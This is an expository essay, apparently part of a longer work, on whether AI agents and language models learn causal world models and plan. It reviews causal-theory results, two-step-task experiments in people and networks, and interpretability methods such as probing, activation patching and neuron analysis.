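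Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers the effects of interventions, not counterfactuals, which limits one of the uses they suggest for it. Researchers have used causal models to define concepts such as harm, intent and deception, and Richens and Everitt argue that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a model that could support such definitions. But if harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, the recovered model may not be enough to detect it.

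### Whether telling the agent the shift gives the answer away

A common worry about the theorem is that the agent learns of each shift directly from the experimenter. The online post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* compares this to having a sense organ outside the world. A real courier would have to learn of a shift by noticing posters or crowds.

The message "there will be a match" does not include the fact that the main road will be clear half the time, so the agent has to supply that. But it does include the fact that someone has set this variable from outside, which is hard to learn. A courier who merely saw a match would have to consider whether a public holiday had caused both the match and the traffic. To use the message, the agent must also understand the experimenter's list of variables.

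Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge needed for the first is also needed for the second. An agent that copes without the message could ignore it, and the theorem would still apply. This is correct, but in some problems no agent can cope without the message. A courier who hears nothing and sees nothing must choose the same road whatever happens, and so will lose 0.3 on match days or 0.2 when the main road is blocked. The reply therefore helps only where the agent's observations reveal the shift before it has to act.

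In many real situations, an agent can find out what has changed only by acting and watching the result. Yamin and colleagues studied agents that must infer which environment they are in from their own experience and remember it. But an agent can remember enough to distinguish two environments without having a causal model of either. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) instead assumes that the agent has a causal model. The agent assigns a probability to each combination of current state and possible shift, and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Standard planning methods still work with them. This shows how causal knowledge helps an agent handle an unknown shift, but it does not show that the agent must have that knowledge.

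The online post also objects to the phrase "world model" in the paper's title because the proof, like that of the theorem on goals, concerns only behaviour and does not show that the agent consults a model. Richens and Everitt claim only that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model.

### Whether real systems meet the condition

The theorem requires low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each of which the experimenter can switch on, switch off or leave alone, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible shifts, not counting mixtures of them. Richens and Everitt tried their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated problems, but each had only two hidden variables. The simulations don't test whether trained networks satisfy the procedure's assumptions. Language models do well on benchmarks of causal questions, but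 Richens and Everitt acknowledge that researchers dispute how the models do it.

They expect that an agent that can handle fewer shifts would still have some causal knowledge, but not the full model. A courier who adapts to sports matches but not to roadworks should know how matches affect traffic. This weaker claim is more useful in practice, because researchers can test a system on particular shifts and draw conclusions about particular causal links.

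The theorem also implies that a system without a causal model must do badly under some shift. For example, the imitators that saw the expert's previous action had learned the wrong causes, and some played badly despite their high accuracy on the recordings.

The result also implies a limit on what training can achieve. Suppose a program learns only from records of matches and traffic, and these are consistent both with matches causing jams and with jams causing matches. No training method can then guarantee good choices under every shift, because the two possibilities call for different choices and the program can't tell from the records which is true. It needs interventions, additional assumptions, or data from the changed conditions. Richens and Everitt therefore say that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but doesn't ensure that it can.

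### Learning to experiment from recordings

Language models learn mostly by predicting recorded text, so it matters whether a program can learn about causes without acting during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) argued that this is possible if the program can intervene later. Recordings of someone investigating cause and effect can show a program how to investigate a new environment, even if they don't reveal how that environment works.

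A program could be trained on recordings of a person who enters a room, tries each switch in turn to see which one controls the lamp, and then uses that switch. The fifth switch never controls the lamp in these recordings. In a room where it does, the program would fail if it had learned only which switches tend to work, but would succeed if it had learned to try them all and use whichever works.

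Lampinen and colleagues trained imitators on demonstrations by an expert that experimented first and then pursued its goal. The imitators learned to do the same, and they discovered and used causal links that had never occurred in the training data. In a more complex environment with visual input, explanations in ordinary language helped the imitators learn such strategies. Language models given a few examples with explanations in their prompt could also apply a strategy of experimenting to new cases.

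This is consistent with the theorem, because the program learns the causal structure of the new environment by intervening in it. This also shows that a program trained only on recordings can move beyond Pearl's lowest level once it can act.

Imitation works here, though it failed for the programs that could see the expert's previous action. The demonstrations probably explain the difference. A driver who is braking in one frame is nearly always braking in the next, so copying the last action predicts very well. Someone testing switches has to do something different each time, so an imitator can't get through the experiment by copying the last action. It still has to use its own past actions, to remember which switches it has tried.

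## Testing for a causal model from behaviour alone

The theorems assume an experimenter who can test an agent on every transition or every shift. Real experimenters can make only a few changes and watch what the agent does. Psychologists learned how to choose those changes by studying habits in animals, and AI researchers have borrowed their tests.

In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and another lever for pellets of a second flavour. The experimenter then feeds it one of the flavours away from the levers and makes it ill. When the rat returns, the levers no longer deliver pellets. A rat that represents what each lever leads to should avoid the lever for the flavour paired with illness. A rat that has stored only the value of pressing should treat both levers alike, because pressing either one has not yet led to a bad outcome. The second lever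 is a control, since a rat that simply felt unwell would press both less. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) calls this the traditional gold standard test. Animals tend to pass it early in training and may fail it after long practice.

### The two-step task

Each animal can take the lever test only once or a few times. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that repeats a similar test on every trial. Seventeen people each did about 200 trials. On each trial, they chose between two options, here called A and B. Option A led to screen a 70% of the time and to screen b otherwise, and option B did the reverse. Each screen offered two further options that sometimes paid money. The chances of payment drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

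Trials with an unusual transition are the informative ones. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on screen b, and wins. If reward strengthens the choice that preceded it, this person should choose A again. Someone who uses the 70/30 probabilities should switch to B, which is more likely to lead to screen b. If both screens were worth 0.5 and the win raises b to 0.6, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, while B is worth 0.57.

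| Last trial | Tendency if reward strengthens choices | Tendency if using the transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, money | repeat | repeat |
| Usual screen, no money | switch | switch |
| Unusual screen, money | repeat | switch |
| Unusual screen, no money | switch | repeat |

People used both model-free and model-based strategies. Reward made 14 of the 17 participants more likely to repeat their choice. In 10, the effect of reward depended on the transition, as it should for someone using a model. Seven participants showed both effects. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula that mixed the values from the two strategies. The median weight was 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the model-based ones.

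### Changing rewards and changing effects

The two-step task does not show what kind of model people use, because a successor representation, which stores the places an action tends to lead to, predicts the same choices as a one-step model. In the maze with two boxes, only a change in where the rooms led distinguished them. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar comparison with people.

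In the first experiment, 58 people watched short sequences of pictures. Two starting pictures each led through a middle picture to an end picture with a reward. The researchers then swapped either the two rewards or the links between the middle and end pictures, and showed people the changed sequences without the starting pictures. Either swap reversed which starting picture was better. People then rated the starting pictures.

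As in the maze, a learner with only stored values would fail after either swap, and one with a one-step model would adapt to both. People changed their ratings more after the rewards moved than after the links did, and more in both cases than in a control condition without changes. This fits a mixture of a successor representation and a one-step model.

A second experiment, in which people moved a figure through the rooms of a castle, tested whether the earlier result arose just because people find new links harder to learn than new rewards. In one condition the links stayed the same, but a large reward appeared in a room that people had learned not to enter. A successor representation based on their old route would miss this reward. People did about as badly here as when the links changed, and the odds that they switched to the better first move were about half what they were after an ordinary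 change of reward. This counts against the explanation that new links are just harder to learn.

Even passing the test fully would not show that people predicted outcomes at the moment of choice. They could have replayed the earlier sequences in their heads while learning about the change, and so corrected their stored values before they had to choose.

### How a habit can look like a plan

A program without forecasts can also pass the two-step test itself. Akam and colleagues found this while looking for a version suitable for animals. The original is so random that planning barely helps. In their simulations, a planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and a learner that just repeated rewarded choices on 55.8%. So they made a simpler version. Each option led to its usual screen 80% of the time, and each screen offered only one further action. One screen gave a reward 80% of the time and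 the other 20%, and these odds swapped from time to time. The planner now earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the simple learner on 59.4%.

But the simple learner now also seemed to take transitions into account, although its learning rule did not use them. This happened because when it began a trial with a strong preference for one option, that option was usually the right one, and the right option produced a different mix of events from the wrong one.

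| Event | After the right option | After the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | 64% | 16% |
| Usual screen, no reward | 16% | 64% |
| Unusual screen, reward | 4% | 16% |
| Unusual screen, no reward | 16% | 4% |

A reward on an unusual screen is therefore a sign that the learner picked the wrong option, probably because its preference was weak. The learner is less likely to repeat that choice, but not because it has worked out anything about the transition. The error disappears if the statistical analysis also accounts for whether each choice was the right one. In the original task, the effect is so small that Akam and colleagues do not think it undermines the human results.

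Better statistics do not catch every imitation. Another of their programs treats the last outcome as a cue, and can learn four responses by model-free learning:

- after a reward on screen a, choose A;
- after a reward on screen b, choose B;
- after no reward on screen a, choose B;
- after no reward on screen b, choose A.

These responses match the model-user's column in the first table exactly, even after the correction, but the program never computes where A or B leads. It has learned that choosing B after a win on screen b is usually followed by another win. Its choices depend only on the last trial, whereas a planner's depend on many earlier ones, so an experimenter can tell the two apart by checking whether trials before the last one affect the choice.

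A more sophisticated program also passes that check. It tracks the probability that screen a is currently the better one. Starting from 50%, one reward on screen a raises this to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%, less a small allowance for the chance that the screens have just swapped. The program then chooses A if screen a is probably better and B if not. Over many trials, its choices looked very much like the planner's, and it earned about as much reward. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting detailed models of each to the choices. This program estimates a hidden condition of the world, but it uses a stored response to that condition instead of making a forecast.

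### A network that passes

These imitations matter for AI because training can produce them in a neural network. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a model-free method to train a small recurrent network on a version of the two-step task. In each episode, one randomly chosen screen gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The network's inputs included its last action and the reward that followed. After training, they froze the network's weights, but it could still learn within an episode by carrying information forward in its activations. Its choices showed the full pattern expected of a model-user. A network that did not receive the rewards as input performed at chance.

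The 2016 paper warned, citing Akam and colleagues, that the pattern had other possible explanations. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) then reported the same result in eight separately trained networks and examined the influence of the last five trials, which rules out the program with four fixed responses. They suggested that the brain's prefrontal cortex might also acquire model-based learning through training by a model-free process.

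Later work points to the running probability instead. Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained similar networks and found that the planner and the program with a running probability both fitted the choices better than simpler programs. But only the program with a running probability gave choice probabilities that matched the networks' from trial to trial, and the resemblance grew with training. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* measured how far each outcome moved such a network's preference, given the preference it already had. The result again resembled inference about which screen was better rather than model-based learning, with small distortions that depended on earlier inputs.

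One remedy is to change the transitions as well. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the usual and unusual transitions occasionally swap. A win on screen b then no longer implies that B is the right choice, so the four fixed responses stop working. A program could still choose correctly by tracking two hidden facts, which screen gives the reward and which option leads where, and storing a response for each of the four combinations. But the second fact is information about the transition function. The more changes a test includes, the more of the model an imitation has to contain, although it may still not forecast anything.

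Researchers have given the task to language models too. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) described each trial in text and concluded that GPT-3 took a deliberate, model-based approach. *CogBench* (2024) uses 20 rounds of the task to score language models for "model-basedness". Such a score describes a pattern of choices, which the programs above can produce without planning. A language model may also have been trained on descriptions of the task, since psychologists had used it widely for years.

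### Extra thinking time

Another kind of test keeps the task the same but varies how long the program can compute before it acts. Extra time can help a program that searches through possible futures, because it can look further ahead or compare more moves, but it doesn't help a program that only recalls a stored answer. Experimenters can run a recurrent network for several steps on the same input, as they have with one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, or let a language model write more before it answers.

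An improvement with extra computing time suggests planning, but many other computations also take time. A network may need several steps to pass information from one side of an image to the other, and may be unable to determine its location until it has done so. A program with noisy estimates can average several of them. A language model adds a long column of numbers more reliably if it can write down the running total, which is not a prediction. A program that stores its past experience can also use the extra time to replay it.

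If a longer pause doesn't improve performance, that result is also inconclusive. The planner may already have finished, or its training may not have prepared it for the longer pause.

Comparing problems makes the test more informative. Two mazes might look equally complicated, but the tempting first turn is correct in one and leads to a dead end ten moves later in the other. Time spent working out the current position should help equally in both, while time spent looking ahead should help more in the second, and the amount needed should grow with the distance to the dead end. A network might still recognise dead ends through pattern-matching steps that happen to take longer for distant ones, so this comparison is not conclusive either.

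Response times in people are ambiguous in the same way. In the picture experiment, people took longer to answer after a change in the links than after a change in the rewards. Momennejad and colleagues take this as a possible sign that people switched to slower, step-by-step calculation when they needed it.

### Taxi directions without a map

When a language model is trained to continue sequences from a world with known rules, researchers can test whether its continuations obey those rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with the streets of Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote a set of directions for each, such as "north, east, east". They then trained transformers to predict the next direction. The transformers never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846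 one-way links between them.

One transformer was trained on shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random wandering. Given start and end points that were not in the training data, all three produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

The usual check on such a model is whether its next step is legal. Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show that a program can do well on this check without any information about the board. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when the chosen column is full.

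They therefore tested longer continuations. Going one block north and then one east can lead to the same corner as going east and then north. If the destination is also the same, whatever is legal after one route is legal after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. If the routes end at different corners, the model should accept some continuations after one route and reject them after the other. The table gives the share of cases each transformer got right. It also includes results from a probe that read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations.

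| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The figures for the next turn are rounded, and no transformer was perfect. For the scores in the last two columns, a transformer counts as accepting a turn if it gives it a probability above 1%. A transformer trained on shortest routes can be expected to give some legal but wasteful turns less than that. Some of its low score for telling places apart may therefore reflect a bias towards short routes rather than mistakes about the streets. This bias doesn't explain why it treats the same place differently depending on how the taxi got there.

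Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each transformer's directions implied, using real streets wherever the directions allowed. Even for the transformer trained on random wandering, the map contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct directions as often as the transformer made them, the map was much closer to the real one, so the transformer's errors were not just random slips.

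### What detours reveal

The researchers used detours to test whether these faults matter in practice. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the transformer's choice with a random legal turn and let it continue from there. A legal route to the destination always remained, so a driver with a map would find a new way there.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
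|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The table shows how many routes were still legal. Sequences in the first training set average about 40 items, so if 1% of turns are detours, roughly a third of routes would include at least one. About a third failed, which suggests that a single detour was often enough to make a route fail.

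The third transformer handled detours well, although half the time it failed to recognise the same place reached by two routes. Its training on random routes had included the kinds of positions that detours lead to, so it had less to infer. A detour test is therefore most informative when the detours lead to positions that were not covered in the program's training. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a transformer trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on artificially generated games kept making legal moves.

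Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. Different sets of clues can leave the same arrangements possible. For example, "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob in seat 2" and "Ann is in seat 1 and Cal in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement, so any further statement is consistent with both or with neither. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it allowed the same further statements after both only 21% of the time. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be much more consistent.

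In 2025 Vafa and colleagues reported a similar gap in physics. A transformer they trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted the planets' positions well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity. A program can continue an orbit by extending its shape, without modelling the force that holds the planet in it, but this method fails when something changes the forces.

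### Asking about causes

Researchers can also ask a language model what causes what, but its training text already contains many of the answers. A model that says smoking causes cancer may be repeating a sentence from that text. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that language models may talk about causes in this way without being able to infer them.

An examiner can separate memory from inference by writing questions whose answers are in no textbook. In the shop example, holidays raised both prices and demand, so the shop sold out more often when prices were high, even though high prices made selling out less likely. A model could answer correctly by recalling that high prices put customers off. If the examiner changes the figures so that a high price makes selling out more likely, only a model that calculates from them should change its answer. The examiner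 can also replace "price" and "holiday" with invented words, so that general knowledge doesn't help.

The questions in CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, cover all three of Pearl's levels, and some are set in stories that use nonsense words or contradict common sense. Corr2Cause, from the same year, tests whether a program can work out what causes what from statements about which variables are correlated. For example, suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and no other variable is involved. Then A and B must both be causes of C, because if C caused either of them, A and B would normally be correlated too.

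The language models first tested on Corr2Cause did little better than guessing. Further training on Corr2Cause questions raised their scores, but the scores fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions, so the models had largely learned the wording. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that these scores are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers can test any model by making the same changes.

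A model that keeps its score after such changes is making causal inferences, even if it learned the formula from a textbook. But the text of a CLadder question describes which variables influence which, so a correct answer shows that the model can use a causal description it has just read, not that it has an accurate one of its own or uses one when it acts. Similarly, in Drummond and Niv's example, someone knows their new address but still turns towards the old one.

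### Why failures say more than successes

A failure under a well-chosen change is good evidence about how a program works. The first taxi transformer lost its way after a detour, which showed that it was not choosing turns from an accurate map of where it then was. But that conclusion applies only to that change at that moment. People in the picture experiment often failed to use links they had just learned, which doesn't show that people cannot reason about links. A program may also fail because it did not notice the change, or because it searched a good model badly.

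A success always has several possible explanations. Each improvement to the two-step task ruled out one imitation, but a more elaborate one could take its place. A list like Block's would pass any test, but the list needed for a varied test with unfamiliar changes would be implausibly long. Passing such a test can therefore make it very likely that a program contains information about consequences. It still can't show whether the program used that information to compute a forecast or had worked out its response during training. Finding that out requires looking inside the program.

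## Reading and altering the internals of a neural network

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can record all its activations while it runs, or overwrite some of them partway through and let the computation continue. Finding out what the activations mean is harder. Researchers use probes to read information from activations, and interventions to find out what the network does with it.

### Probes and what they can be compared with

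To build a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs, save the activations, and label each input with the property they are looking for, such as whether a door is open. They train a small classifier on most of these examples and test it on the rest. The usual choice is a linear probe, which gives each possible answer k a score:

l_k = Σ_i w_ki g_i

Here g is the list of activations and w_k is the list of learned weights for answer k. The probe outputs the answer with the highest score. Suppose the activations are 0.9 and −0.2, and the weights are 2 and 1 for "open" and −2 and 1 for "closed". The scores are 1.6 and −2.0, so the probe outputs "open".

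A linear probe can do very little computation of its own. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, using probes with as few as 160 weights. But if the input shows a door directly, even a probe this small can read the door's state from almost any network, trained or not. A probe that predicts a program's future moves may likewise rely on features of the board that make those moves likely. Bush and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw input and measured how much better the probes on the network's activations did.

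A larger probe might also itself learn to work out the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They studied ELMo, a language network that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to identify the word's part of speech from those numbers. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so they reasoned that a probe could get them right only by memorising each word's label.

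| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe did almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between accuracy on real and random labels was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because individual words are easier to identify from it.

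*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task with random labels is unnatural. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best probe for that task simply memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74% of the random labels right. This made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that such success is due to the probe alone.

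A control is most useful when it tests a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a language model's written reasoning will help the model when researchers insert it elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early an activation came. To test for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better than these controls.

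Even a probe that passes every check shows only that the information is decodable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the model doesn't need to plan to produce them.

### Changing one part at a time

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the network. Suppose a network steers the mouse in the maze with two boxes, and a door, which the mouse can see from S, now stands between room L and box X. One layer of the network has four units. The table shows their activations when the door is open and when it is closed, and how strongly each unit pushes the mouse to the left.

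| Unit | Push to the left | Door open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each activation by its push and adding up the results gives the log-odds of going left, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of going left. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). With the door open, the log-odds are 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the mouse goes left 92% of the time. With the door closed, they are −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, so it goes left 33% of the time.

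In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on the clean input, in which the door is open, but replaces one unit's activation with its value from the run on the altered input, in which the door is closed.

| Unit replaced | Log-odds of left | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 92% |
| A | −0.5 | 38% |
| B | 2.3 | 91% |
| C | 2.5 | 92% |
| D | 2.5 | 92% |

Unit A carries most of the information that affects the choice. A probe could read the door's state perfectly from unit C, but the network doesn't use that unit to choose.

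The same change in log-odds can change a probability by different amounts, depending on the starting probability. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) notes that a drop of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%. If the mouse's log-odds fell by the same amount from 2.5, it would still go left 65% of the time.

The result of patching also depends on the altered input. If it differs from the clean input in many ways, patching will pick out many parts of the network that are irrelevant to the question. Jenner and colleagues made small random changes to chess positions and kept those that greatly affected a strong network's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network's. This made patching more likely to pick out something more sophisticated than simple pattern recognition.

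The researcher can also patch the other way, copying A's open-door value into the closed-door run. This raises the log-odds from −0.7 to 2.3, 94% of the difference between the two runs, so A is nearly sufficient to produce the open-door choice. In real networks, a part can be sufficient without being necessary. If a second unit carried the same information and either one was enough, replacing A alone would change nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that many behaviours depend on redundant pathways of this kind.

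Ablation is simpler because it doesn't need a second input. Setting A to zero lowers the log-odds to 0.5 and the probability of going left to 62%. But some units are never zero in normal operation, and later layers may malfunction when they receive an unfamiliar value, so one can use the unit's average activation instead. Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random parts of the same size to compare the damage, and checking whether unrelated behaviour also changes. When Hanna and Ameisen zeroed random parts of language models, performance sometimes fell, but amplifying random parts did not improve it. An intervention that improves a network's performance is therefore more convincing evidence than one that impairs it.

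Steering adds a direction to the activations, often the weights of a probe:

g ← g + α w_k

The number α sets the strength of the push. If steering towards "closed" makes the mouse go right, the network probably uses the steering direction, although a very large α can also force a change by pushing the activations far outside their normal range. If steering has no effect, the researcher may have the wrong direction. In the toy network, a probe that relied entirely on unit C would be perfectly accurate, but steering with its weights would have no effect.

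### Interventions that wake a dormant pathway

Patching a direction that runs across several units can cause a subtler error. Suppose someone patches the direction in which C and D rise and fall together. When the door closes, C falls by 2 and D stays the same, so their sum falls by 2. The patch must reproduce this fall by moving both units equally, so it lowers each by 1. D is now at −1, a value it had in neither run, and the log-odds drop from 2.5 to 0.5.

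Replacing C and D completely with their closed-door values has no effect, because C doesn't affect the output and D doesn't vary with the door. Patching along this direction makes the network appear to use it to represent the door because the patch lets C's variation with the door change D, which can affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found this illusion in a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They patched a single direction in one layer, which reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference. The illusion also appeared when they patched 100 directions at once.

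*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful. If the aim is to control a network, an edit that works is useful however it works. But I don't think this helps much in telling whether the network normally uses the information. Patching the whole layer is a good check, though a mismatch doesn't prove there is an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a direction Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also has a larger effect than patching everything at the same place.

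### Networks that play Othello

The best-known early study to combine a probe with an intervention used the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict a legal next move.

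A probe with a hidden layer identified the contents of the squares with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26% for a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced it. On boards that could occur in a game, the network made an average of 2.68 wrong predictions without the edit and 0.12 with it.

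In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes had done badly in this study because they looked for black and white, while the network represented each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for this property was highly accurate, and adding the probe's direction to the activations was enough to change the predicted moves. A probe can therefore fail because researchers are looking for the wrong property.

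These experiments show that the network represents the current position and uses it, but a world model would also need the rule for flipping discs. The network must contain something with the same effect as this rule, since it computes the board from a list of moves. A researcher could add a possible move to the list, run the network again, and read the resulting board with the probe, but then the researcher would be the one trying out the move. The network's task requires only the present board, and the experiments don't show that it represents positions that haven't occurred yet.

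Later work suggests that OthelloGPT's knowledge of the rules is fragmented. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 online post, reports that the network tracks the board using many narrow rules for particular squares. Vafa and colleagues (2025) further trained a network of this type to output the whole board. Some of its boards were wrong but had exactly the same legal next moves as the real ones, so it had apparently learned only as much about the board as its original task required.

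### Features, circuits and single neurons

A probe can find only what researchers think of looking for. Another approach is to split the activations into meaningful parts first and label them afterwards. Hanna and Ameisen do this with transcoders, small networks that each imitate one of a language model's MLP layers (the layers that process each word separately). A transcoder turns the layer's input h into a long list of numbers z, and then uses z to predict the layer's output:

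z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec

Training pushes most of the numbers in z to zero on any input. Each number is called a feature and is ideally active for only one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

They then link the features into a causal graph, called a circuit, in which each arrow shows how much one feature directly raises another. For the text "The capital of Texas is", arrows might run from features for "capital" and "Texas" to a feature for "Austin", and from there to the output. To test the graph, they can set the "Austin" feature to zero and see whether the answer changes. The arrows are exact only if the model's attention, which controls how information moves between words, stays fixed. The transcoders also only approximate the layers they replace.

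Features have been less reliable than researchers hoped. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that by 2024–2025, different teams were getting different features from the same model. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to the label.

Researchers had turned to features because single neurons, the units inside MLP layers, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. Counting each neuron's positive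 and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. But thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% are not comparable. Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL is about 70%, based on a sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

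Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with learned features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. However, they still found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

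*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, which explains a pairing that looks arbitrary from the inputs alone. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons also steer models about as well as methods that need training.

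Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. Nanda also doubts that readable neurons will give a complete picture, since a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to a dangerous plan in combination with another. This second objection matters for the study of planning because labels on single neurons would not be enough to show a forecast, which links an action to its result, or planning, which compares several such results. The labels could still make it easier to trace the links in the network itself rather than in an approximate copy.

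### The evidence a claim of planning needs

To show that a network plans, researchers need to find a representation of the future inside it, evidence that it evaluates alternatives, and an intervention that changes its behaviour as predicted. Bush and colleagues apply a similar three-part standard to their Sokoban-playing network.

In the mouse example, a represented future could be a route to box X that a probe can read while the mouse is still at S. The probe must do better than one trained on the raw input and pass suitable controls. But a mouse that always goes left out of habit might also have a readable route.

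Evidence that the network compares alternatives is harder to get. An example would be the network representing the route to X, then replacing it with the route to Y because the door was closed, all before the mouse moved. If a representation of the future guides the choice but there is no sign of such a comparison, the network is looking ahead but has not been shown to plan.

Researchers need to predict the effect of an edit before they make it. If they edit the network's representation of going left so that it leads to an empty box, the mouse should turn right. If the mouse only hesitates at S, the edit may just have damaged the network. The edit should also work better than random edits of the same size and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

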